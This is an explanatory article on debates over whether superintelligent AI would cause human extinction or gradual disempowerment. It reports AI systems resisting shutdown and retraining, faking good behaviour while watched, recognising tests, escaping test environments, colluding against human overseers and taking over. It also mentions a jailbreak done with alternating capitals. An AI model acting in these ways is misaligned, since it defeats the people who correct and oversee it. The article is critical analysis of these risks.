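# Would advanced AI lead to human extinction or human obsolescence?

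## What extinction and obsolescence mean, and who is arguing

Several companies are trying to build a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Researchers disagree about what would happen to people if one of them succeeds. Some expect such a system to kill everyone. Others expect people to survive but lose their jobs and their influence, because machines would do whatever employers and governments once needed humans for, either better or more cheaply. Still others think neither outcome follows.

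The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, another leading AI company. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

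Colleagues who were staying at Anthropic then backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In a post that Axios reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he added that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who works on supervising AI systems whose output people struggle to check, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years.

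Critics suspected that the warnings were marketing, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful and Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That suspicion is harder to apply to Coxon, who gave up his equity to leave, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. The size of his audience is little evidence of that either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observes that more senior people had given much the same warning since 2023, and that people can come to believe a claim because they keep running into it, whether or not it is true. Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low and did not explain how a later system would kill everyone,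 as the news site GDN Online noted.

Marks refers to "the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026) asks what could be *similarly* bad. He uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, an exposure (what stands to be lost) and its vulnerability to the hazard. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, had just told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. Benthall objects that this comparison changes the exposure from human lives to human independence, since chickens are in no danger of extinction.

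Other statements from that week also shift from one outcome to another. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was joining its board, wrote that without better methods humans would permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and that "most people could die" if they did. The death of most people, the death of all people, and survival without control are separate predictions, and evidence for one may not support another.

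### Extinction, collapse, disempowerment, obsolescence

*Human extinction* is the death of every human being. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply this literally, so a population that can no longer have children is not extinct while any of its members live. They argue that showing AI would cause a disaster is not enough to show that it would cause extinction, because people live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented catastrophe. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why attempts to intervene would fail and why every group of survivors would die out.

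In an *irreversible collapse*, some people survive but permanently lose the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. A rebuilt civilisation could count as a recovery even if it did not resemble the present one. Scholars often class both extinction and irreversible collapse as existential risks. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, defines an existential risk as a threat either to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently destroy most of its potential. The term also covers some futures in which everybody is alive.

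*Disempowerment* is humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future, whether or not people survive and live well. It could happen through an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control of human affairs against the will of humans. It could also happen without a seizure, as firms, governments and households replace people with machines step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this second route *gradual disempowerment* in their 2025 paper of the same name, and distinguish two degrees of it.

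In *relative* disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. The paper's cultural parallel is the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. Machines might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure people depend on because humans account for so little of the demand. Kulveit and colleagues think this could go as far as extinction, so one category can lead to another over time.

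People disagree about whether relative disempowerment is a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to goals it chose. Some people who work on existential risk would not call a future disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if no present-day humans were in it.

*Obsolescence* is the condition in which machines do everything that humans were needed for, better or more cheaply. People can lose their usefulness without losing power. A bus driver who retires when her route goes driverless is obsolete as a driver, but she still votes, owns her house and can take the bus company to court. People can also lose power while staying rich. A rich man under a court-ordered guardianship may live in comfort while someone else decides where he lives and how to spend his money.

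These are single cases, though. The hard question is what happens when everyone is in the driver's position at once, because her pension and vote depend on a society that still needs most of its members.

### How the systems work

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The system is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text, compares its guesses about what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later guesses. Further training rewards the network for giving answers that graders prefer and for completing tasks. Developers choose the examples and the rewards, but the training process sets the numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them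 what the system will do in a new situation. This is why Marks writes that developers cannot program an AI to behave as they would like in the way they can with ordinary software.

*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, and a system that does not is *misaligned*. Marks says current methods can nudge systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably do more. He says the plan, insofar as one exists, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment that they can align their successors better than people can align current systems. Misalignment is more dangerous in an *AI agent* than in a chatbot, whose bad answers somebody may notice. An agent uses tools such as software and the internet to take a series of actions towards a goal, so it can take hundreds of steps towards the wrong goal before anyone looks.

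No publicly known system is a superintelligence as of December 2026. The strongest systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Axios described great leaps within a single year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. The methods for controlling these systems are less impressive. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in the summer that models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Coxon said that models can tell when they are in a test, and called this a daily fact of the job.

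AI's growing ability to do AI research matters more to this dispute than any of its other abilities. If a system can build a better version of itself, and that version can do the same, capabilities might improve faster than people can follow. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is the basis of Hubinger's fear of superintelligence. The idea is sixty years old, and the wider worry dates back 160 years.

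### The argument since 1863

In June 1863, The Press in New Zealand printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, who later wrote the satirical novel *Erewhon*. Butler wrote that machines were evolving, with usefulness to humans playing the part that natural selection plays among animals, and that they would become the superior race. Humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expected people to be well fed and probably happier than before, because machines would still need them for maintenance and, above all, to make more machines. Humans in his account lose power but do not become obsolete. He allowed, however, that machines might one day reproduce without help, which would remove their main reason to keep humans comfortable. The letter ends by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, and it is hard to tell how serious he was.

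Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took up Butler's idea in a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He expected intellectuals to resist thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He also argued that machines do not die and can become smarter by interacting with one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way *Erewhon* describes.

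In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge later quoted the passage at length in *Technological Singularity*.

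Nearly all of today's alignment research addresses that proviso. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not predicting doom. In earlier remarks, Good (1962) preferred that there eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He also thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive before 2000, and that error is a reason to be cautious about predicted dates.

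Fear of obsolescence has its own history. In *Will the computer outwit man*, Burck (1964) distinguished the worry about mass unemployment, which he dismissed, from the prospect that computers would make most people humiliatingly inferior.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the two fears together in a magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until the price of these rose beyond human reach. People would then die out, without being attacked, because they could not afford to live. Moravec allowed that governments could tax the robots to support people in style, perhaps for a long while.

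Joy also quoted, with evident discomfort, a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. It describes people handing one decision after another to machines, because the machines make better decisions, until switching them off would amount to suicide. The passage also describes an alternative in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everybody else. Joy added the danger of self-replication, since a robot that can copy itself may quickly become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that societies should give up certain lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

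Within weeks, Brown and Duguid (2000) replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, charging Joy with tunnel vision for leaving people out of his view of technology. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear reactor in every home and pessimists had predicted an apocalypse. Both had overlooked the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours that greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable a year before, was running into boycotts. They added that warnings such as Joy's help set such forces in motion and so help prevent the predicted outcome.

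Part of the reply is now out of date. Brown and Duguid thought that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. Their argument about institutions does not depend on those claims, and it is still a good short explanation of why a dangerous capability need not lead to a disaster. But it has a weakness that neither side examined in 2000. The restraints Brown and Duguid list all consist of people whom companies and governments had some reason to heed, because they bought things, paid taxes, voted or could refuse to work. If machines made those people unnecessary, the restraints might weaken too.

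### The four positions

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it soon with methods like today's. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could permanently lose their influence without any attack, as machines replace them in the economy, culture and the state. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology that people and institutions can keep under control. The economist Robin Hanson argues that humans could survive alongside far more capable machines if both followed the same laws and respected the same property rights.

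## The case that a superintelligence would kill everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has worked on the technical side of alignment for two decades. Its 2025 essay *The Problem* summarizes its case for expecting extinction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book from the same year by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its head, Nate Soares, makes the case at greater length. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon and forcefully.

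Their argument has six steps.

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Training selects for behaviour and gives developers no way to write goals into the system.
3. The goals the system ends up with therefore differ from what humans want.
4. Almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to gather resources and prevent interference.
5. If humans come into conflict with a much more capable agent, the agent wins.
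6. Humans then die, either as a side effect of what the agent builds or because they could get in its way.

Each of the six steps relies on the ones before it, so a high probability for the conclusion requires a very high probability for every step. Someone who gave each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of extinction at about 53%. A 90% chance of extinction requires an average of about 98% per step. MIRI has that much confidence because it thinks many different goals and events would all lead to extinction.

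### Why progress would not stop at human level

As evidence that machines can surpass human ability, MIRI points out that they keep doing so. It says that within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game or records of human play and was better than any person after three days.

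The essay also compares computer hardware with the brain, noting that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A much larger human brain would require a birth canal too wide for walking upright, whereas an AI system can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also points to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design increasingly capable successors.

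People disagree about how much of this carries over from Go to science or war. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times in a few days, but nobody can run a war or a drug trial that way. People also disagree about whether intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising. Still, the argument requires only that machines can become much better than people at planning, research and strategy, not that they become better at everything or do so by a particular date.

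### Why developers would not get the goals they intended

The word *goal* here describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. In *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, Todd gives the example of a chess program, which has the goal of winning in the sense that its moves make a win more likely. MIRI uses the chess program Stockfish to show that such behaviour can combine a fixed aim with completely flexible means. Stockfish plays to win whatever its opponent does, and changes its plan as soon as the opponent blocks it.

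MIRI expects a superintelligence to behave the same way, because long projects always go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. A system that manages the construction of a power station over three years has to notice each setback, find a way round it and return to the job. Companies want to sell systems that can do this, so they train for persistence. On this view, they cannot get useful persistence without the danger, because a system disposed to work around a late delivery could also work around a person who wants to stop it.

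Developers could accept that if they could choose the goal, but MIRI's central technical claim is that they can't. Many different internal goals would lead to the same good scores in training, so developers can't tell from the scores which goal an AI has.

Researchers divide the difficulty into two problems, using terms that MIRI takes from a paper by Hubinger and colleagues. *Outer alignment* is picking a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue. *Inner alignment* is getting any particular goal into the system. Stories about genies who grant wishes too literally are about outer alignment. MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near facing that problem, because they don't yet know how to give a system a goal they have chosen.

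The argument's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, but it produced creatures with many other aims. People like sugar and fat because those tastes once led their ancestors to nourishing food. Then people invented junk food, which satisfies the taste without the nourishment, and contraception, which separates sex from reproduction. Human aims matched the "training target" of evolution only until technology changed the environment. MIRI expects a trained AI to have similar stand-ins for what its developers rewarded, and expects those stand-ins to diverge from the original target once the system has enough power to reshape its surroundings.

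Evolution is a single case, however, and it had no supervisor. AI developers choose the training examples, inspect the results and start again when they dislike them. MIRI accepts that training is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both settle on the first simple solution that works and build on it, and that this is the similarity that matters. The analogy with evolution can't establish on its own that neural networks learn this way.

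### Would a very intelligent system see that its goal was foolish?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Under this *orthogonality thesis*, a brilliant agent could devote itself to something pointless, a possibility many people find hard to believe.

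*Orthogonality*, an essay in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares' book, explains the orthogonality thesis with tiny cubes of titanium. A competent man who must sell large numbers of these cubes to feed his family can work out how to make them efficiently, and he won't give up halfway because cubes are boring. A hypothetical machine does the same calculations, but the results directly control its actions, so it makes cubes without any further reason. It could get top marks on an ethics exam by calculating what a good person would do, but those calculations would not determine its own actions.

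Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* stresses that the thesis concerns which designs are possible, and that these include kind systems. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people slide from this modest claim to a much bolder one, that intelligence and motivation will have almost no connection in practice and that alignment is therefore extremely unlikely to succeed. The warning is fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares' essay does not make this mistake, since it grants that any training method will make some goals easier to instil than others. Orthogonality takes away the hope that intelligence brings benevolence with it, but it does not establish how likely a real system is to be hostile or indifferent. The argument relies on its claims about training for that.

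### Why harmless goals lead to the same subgoals

The reason to fear a system with an odd aim, such as making cubes, is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources, keep running and avoid interference. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in his 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence* (2014).

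MIRI gives the example of a system whose goal is to get a ball to the top of a hill. If the system can make plans that take people into account, the question is how it would rank those plans.

- If someone switches the system off, the ball probably stays at the bottom. Plans that prevent this rank higher.
- If the developers retrain it to paint fences instead, nobody will be moving the ball. Plans that prevent retraining rank higher as well.
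- Money, energy and computing power make it easier to move the ball, to repair whatever breaks and to keep the ball in place afterwards, so it is nearly always worth having more of them.
- A person who stands in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall.

None of this requires fear of death or dislike of people. The list would barely change if the goal were a cure for a disease or the proof of a theorem instead of the ball.

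Instrumental convergence depends on the kind of goal a system has, as well as on its having one. A system that moved a ball and then stopped would have no use for a planet's worth of resources. But even a limited goal can lead a system to keep acquiring resources. In 2014, Bostrom considered a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so if it has no other goal, it may go on building equipment to check. This argument applies to an agent that tries to maximise its probability of success and values nothing else. It is much weaker for an agent that stops once it has probably succeeded, or one that also places value on how it does the job.

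The subgoals lead to conflict only if the system is also strong enough to expect to win. A weak system would usually do better to cooperate, because if it grabbed resources, people would notice and shut it down.

### Why humans would lose, and why they would die

In an essay, MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think ten thousand times faster than normal people. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to beat humanity because they would have better technology, just as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

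MIRI acknowledges that faster thinking would not speed up invention by the same factor, because experiments also take time. But when testing is expensive, engineers find ways to do less of it. The designers of space probes, for example, plan with great care and rely on simulations, and a fast-thinking system could do the same for every project. It could also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which can be built and tested faster than anything on a human scale.

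Stuart Russell, whose AI textbook is the most widely used, compares a conflict with a superintelligence to playing chess against a computer, with the world as the board. But unlike chess players, who start with equal pieces, humans would start with an advantage, because they control the armies, the factories and the AI's off switch. MIRI replies that a superintelligence would stay useful or unnoticed until its position was secure, and that it could prepare several plans at once, only one of which would have to succeed.

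Extinction, strictly defined, means that everyone dies, so a superintelligence could defeat humanity without causing it. MIRI gives three reasons why defeat would lead to extinction. First, people need air, water, food and sunlight, and the matter and energy in these have other uses. Second, people could build another superintelligence with different goals, which makes them a threat even if they are otherwise harmless. Third, if self-copying machines spread quickly, their waste and heat could make the planet uninhabitable within months, killing people as a side effect, much as builders destroy the crabgrass on a construction site. This outline of the argument leaves open two questions about biology, engineering and resources, which are whether a superintelligence would have the physical means to kill everyone and whether sparing people would require it to give up much.

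### Why there might be no second try

Engineers normally learn from failure. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the fault, and later aircraft are safer. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method breaks down for superintelligence. They distinguish *Before*, when an AI system could not kill everyone even if that served its goals, from *After*, when it could. Developers can test their methods only in *Before*, but the methods have to work in *After*, when a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

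Good behaviour in weak systems is less reassuring than one might expect. Suppose you were considering making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and you first tried him out as pretend dictator of your town. He behaved well, but the townspeople were watching and could still refuse him the job, so a power-hungry Bob would have behaved well too. If a decent Bob and a power-hungry Bob were equally likely to pass the trial, his passing it doesn't change the odds of which one he is.

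The problem can arise even if a system isn't pretending. Its aims might match its developers' wishes only under ordinary conditions, as a taste for sugar once matched good nutrition. Watching the system under those conditions would not reveal the difference. *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, also in the supplement, therefore draws its evidence from strange and high-pressure cases, including many in which models have lied, cheated or encouraged users' delusions.

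The supplement uses Newton's mechanics to show how a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions. The theory passed test after test, and the only hints of trouble were small anomalies, such as a slight unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Yet an engineer who relied on it to send cargo at nearly the speed of light would have missed the target, despite the extensive evidence for the theory.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* identifies two claims at the core of the case: developers can train agents only on tasks that people can grade, in settings where no disaster is possible, and nobody can predict what those agents will do with far greater intelligence and reach. It judges this argument much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim. A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* agreed that the periods before and after agents gain this power differ,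 but pointed out that they might be alike in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

The risk also depends on how quickly AI improves. If progress is gradual, developers can test each system shortly before they build a slightly stronger one. One reader of *The Problem*, on the forum LessWrong, thought that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make a takeover about a third as likely. The counterargument in the discussion of the *non-review* was that a method must still work in both the old and the new conditions, even if the change between them is gradual.

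Gradual progress narrows the gap in ability between the last system that people can safely test and the first one that they can't. But the first system with a real chance of taking over still faces a choice that none of its predecessors faced. How much this matters depends on whether the system's goals would give it a reason to take over. The argument that developers get only one try is therefore a reason to think that getting those goals wrong would be more dangerous, but it doesn't show that developers will get them wrong.

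### Why not train it to be kind?

Companies already train their systems to be helpful and harmless, and most users find that they are. MIRI compares this training to teaching a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns that certain acts bring certain results, but it doesn't come to share your wish to stay alive.

*Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* describes a less dramatic failure of the same sort. For a while, ChatGPT refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but answered if the user typed the question in alternating capital and small letters. It had learned to refuse in the situations its training covered, but not in a trivially different one. The essay suggests that an AI might likewise behave well on short tasks and badly on long ones, because nobody has time to train it on multiple year-long examples.

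Partial success at alignment might be enough, since a superintelligence with even a slight concern for people could keep them comfortable with negligible effect on its other projects. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that a little concern of the wrong kind would not help. Humans who love nature might still, if they could, rewrite it to get rid of parasites that eat their hosts alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them. Or it might count all living things as "people" and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. For humans to do well, the AI would have to care about the right creatures in the right way, which they regard as a narrow target.

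Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the problem is impossible. Developers could in principle build a system that tries to do what people mean and lets people correct it, so they wouldn't have to list every human value. But Yudkowsky and Soares think this is out of reach for systems that developers train but do not understand. Their examples show that "a little kindness" could mean many things, but not that the bad meanings are more likely in a system that has learned its concepts from an enormous amount of human writing, where "caring about people" seldom means caring about worms.

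### Why would many AI systems not check one another?

There will be many AI systems, so people could have some of them watch the others, much as humans keep dangerous people in check partly through other humans. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* objects that if none of the systems cares about people, they have a common interest in cutting people out. It compares humans to a weak ruler, who can play stronger factions against each other only until they realise that they could split the treasury among themselves. The systems' common interest is greatest just before humans succeed in building an aligned superintelligence, because after that the misaligned ones will never get another chance.

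To rob humans together, the systems would still have to trust one another, which thieves often fail to do. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* suggests that machines could solve this problem better than people can, by inspecting each other's workings or by jointly building a successor that serves both. Robbing humans need not damage an AI's reputation among other AIs, just as taking eggs from hens doesn't make a farmer a thief in his neighbours' eyes.

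AI systems far above human level could plausibly collude against humans. Collusion is less plausible among the first dangerous systems, which may be unable to inspect each other reliably and may gain more by reporting a plot than by joining it. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* notes that people already coordinate despite having very different goals, some of them bad. Yudkowsky and Soares' most general answer is that a scheme for having AIs police each other must itself work the first time.

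### Real but not inevitable

Some people take most of this argument seriously but reject its conclusion. The most prominent is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that Coxon left. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he expects machines that surpass Nobel laureates in most fields within a few years. He asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing as a new country, and writes that it would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to.

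Amodei agrees with MIRI that people can build such systems, that making them is more like growing than building, and that they might win against humanity. He disagrees about what goals they would have. As he describes it, the usual argument is that training on many different tasks will teach a system that power helps with all of them, and that the system will then seek power everywhere. He calls this a vague argument about incentives that its supporters mistake for proof. In his experience, tidy stories about how AI will behave often turn out wrong, and people who don't build the systems underestimate how often.

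He singles out one hidden assumption, that an AI pursues one narrow goal and chooses its methods purely by whether they serve it. But he reports that Anthropic's researchers have found that a model picks up many humanlike characters as it first learns from a vast amount of human writing, and that later training mostly selects among them. Later training can also teach the model how to go about its tasks as well as what to achieve. If he is right, the ball-moving machine is a poor model of the systems that companies are building, and the step from "it has a goal" to "it will seek power" is much weaker.

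AI systems develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and Amodei still worries that some of it could be both persistent and destructive, even without a general drive for power. A model might have absorbed too many stories about machines that rebel. It might conclude that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or that it is in a video game which it wins by eliminating the other players. Amodei also does not rely on AI systems to police each other, because they are trained in similar ways, and perhaps built on a handful of underlying models, so they may all fail in the same way.

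Amodei proposes several defences. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a written constitution, which sets out values and the reasons for them, hoping to form a stable good character. Its researchers study the network's internal workings to catch problems that behaviour doesn't reveal. The company also monitors its models in use and publishes what goes wrong, and Amodei wants laws that require its competitors to be similarly open. He believes that if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good".

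Amodei has an obvious interest in that conclusion, since his company sells the technology, but he also makes concessions that go against that interest. He says that tests before release are unreliable because models can recognise them, and that unnoticed flaws are especially likely to appear as systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful. That is close to the single-try argument. His reply is a set of methods that he hopes will still work on systems more powerful than humans, but nobody has yet tried them on such systems.

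The argument doesn't justify MIRI's near-certainty. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Uncertainty about any of them lowers the probability of extinction. AI Impacts makes much the same argument more cautiously, saying that the goals of advanced systems "may tend to be bad", and concludes only that there is some chance of a bad future. The argument is sound enough to support that conclusion. A 90% estimate requires believing that training will almost always produce goals that are fatal to humans, and the evidence for that is an analogy with evolution and odd behaviour in much weaker systems.

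Amodei favours modest transparency laws now and stricter laws if stronger evidence of danger appears. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence because it expects decisive evidence to arrive too late to act on.

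## The case that humans would lose their place without being attacked

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, does not require the conflict that humans lose in MIRI's argument, and it could happen even if AI improves only in small steps. The idea has had much less attention than the fear of a hostile superintelligence. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* was still introducing it to a general audience, as possibly the hardest kind of AI disaster to stop.

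### Why institutions have served people

A customer in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work to supply it, mostly for their own benefit. They serve her because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needed her work. Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, states and cultures in general have served people fairly well for this sort of reason.

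People steer these systems on purpose by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But the argument rests more on an influence people have without trying, because the systems can't run without them. A government that let its population starve would soon have no workers, taxpayers or soldiers. This influence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

Governments that needed their people have still seized their property and committed genocide. The argument is that this dependence nevertheless set a limit, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If machines could do all the work, a system could fail its people and survive.

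The paper describes three ways this could happen. In the economy, firms that replace their workers stop paying the wages through which people influence what gets made. In culture, harmful ideas have tended to die out with the communities that held them, but AI systems that create and spread ideas could keep them going. In the state, a government that taxes AI companies and polices with machines needs its citizens' money and cooperation less.

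All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what the office running it asked, which is why the paper says that aligning individual systems would not be enough.

The strength of this argument depends on how much people have been treated well because they were needed. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work, but these societies still need most of their other members. Their treatment of retirees is therefore weak evidence of how people would be treated if most were no longer needed.

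### How one firm's savings spread

An insurance company with 5,000 people handling claims might buy an AI system that does the job for a fraction of the cost, dismiss most of the staff and cut its prices. Customers would move to it from its rivals, and it would make a lot of money.

The law still requires a person to review every claim that the company refuses. Following this rule is now one of the company's biggest expenses, so the company hires lobbyists and donates to election campaigns. Politicians have reasons to listen even if nobody bribes them, since the company is growing and pays a lot of tax. It also advertises how quickly its system pays out, sponsors research on the errors of human reviewers, and perhaps buys a newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI.

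Parliament drops the rule. The company dismisses its reviewers, has even more money, and starts campaigning against the next rule. Its former employees can no longer strike or leak a document, and they have less money to give to a campaign of their own. The treasury, which used to collect income tax from them, now depends more on taxing the company's profits.

The tobacco industry set a precedent for this when it spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. With advanced AI, though, nearly every industry would have the same reason to do so at the same time, and the people opposing them would have less and less to bargain with.

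*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the remaining institutions may not push back, because harmful influence can spread between institutions as easily as good influence, and a repair in one can put more strain on another. If the state taxes the insurer and pays the former staff an income, they can eat, but they now need the state more than it needs them, so their position depends on the state staying on their side. Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, compares this to a shell game, because the hard part of the problem always turns out to lie in a different institution from the one being examined.

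That is a good answer to anyone who relies on a single institution to save the rest, but it doesn't show that the institutions would all fail together. Those 5,000 households also vote, and a party that promised to restore the rule might do well. The outcome depends on whether the company gains influence faster than its opponents organise, and the paper doesn't estimate either speed. The paper does suggest things to measure, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how complicated legislation has become.

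### Why nobody has to want it

Suppose the managers of a rival insurer are appalled and keep all their staff. Their policies cost more, so customers leave, and eventually they either copy the first company or close. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments, since a country that insists on human officers and officials may fall behind one that doesn't. Each manager or minister can regret the trend and still have a good reason to go along with it.

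The pressure may begin before machines can do the work alone. People will probably first compete with teams of people and AI assistants, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026). If such a team is faster, its work will win even if the assistants pull that work away from what the team's members value. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that it is hard to go back because, once AI sets the pace of business, a firm needs more AI just to keep up, and its people gradually lose the skills they would need to take over again.

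*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that firms and governments would also compete to meet the wrong goals. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime. AI widens the gap between the two because it can search through vast numbers of strategies, some of which reduce reports by hiding failures or discouraging complaints. Similarly, investors may see their wealth grow on paper while they lose any real say over how it is used.

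Christiano expects people to notice such problems and correct the measures at first. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to correct by themselves, so they use AI for that too, and judge the results by something else they can measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because for a while they really will be getting richer. Some states might slow down, but he expects them to fall behind rapidly in wealth and military power.

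The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this process could end in human extinction. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021), companies buy software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and it soon replaces most of the managers. The more automated companies negotiate faster, so they prefer to deal with one another. Mining, construction, energy and manufacturing firms come to form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Workers retire on generous terms, and goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm. Countries that regulate strictly either relent or decline. By the time people are sure that the companies don't serve them, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. The machines then use up or ruin things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

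Critch tells several versions of the story. Engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending is always the same. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a window, the others keep going and she catches up. So fixing or shutting down one AI system or company might change very little.

Some readers asked why, in the story, a company's AI would let the farmland disappear if it did what its owners wanted and the owners wanted to eat. Critch replied that a board might tell its automated chief executive to stop checking in because the meetings were slowing the company down, even if the AI warned that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but none would dare to do so alone. On this account, the failure lies in the bargaining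 between companies more than in the machines.

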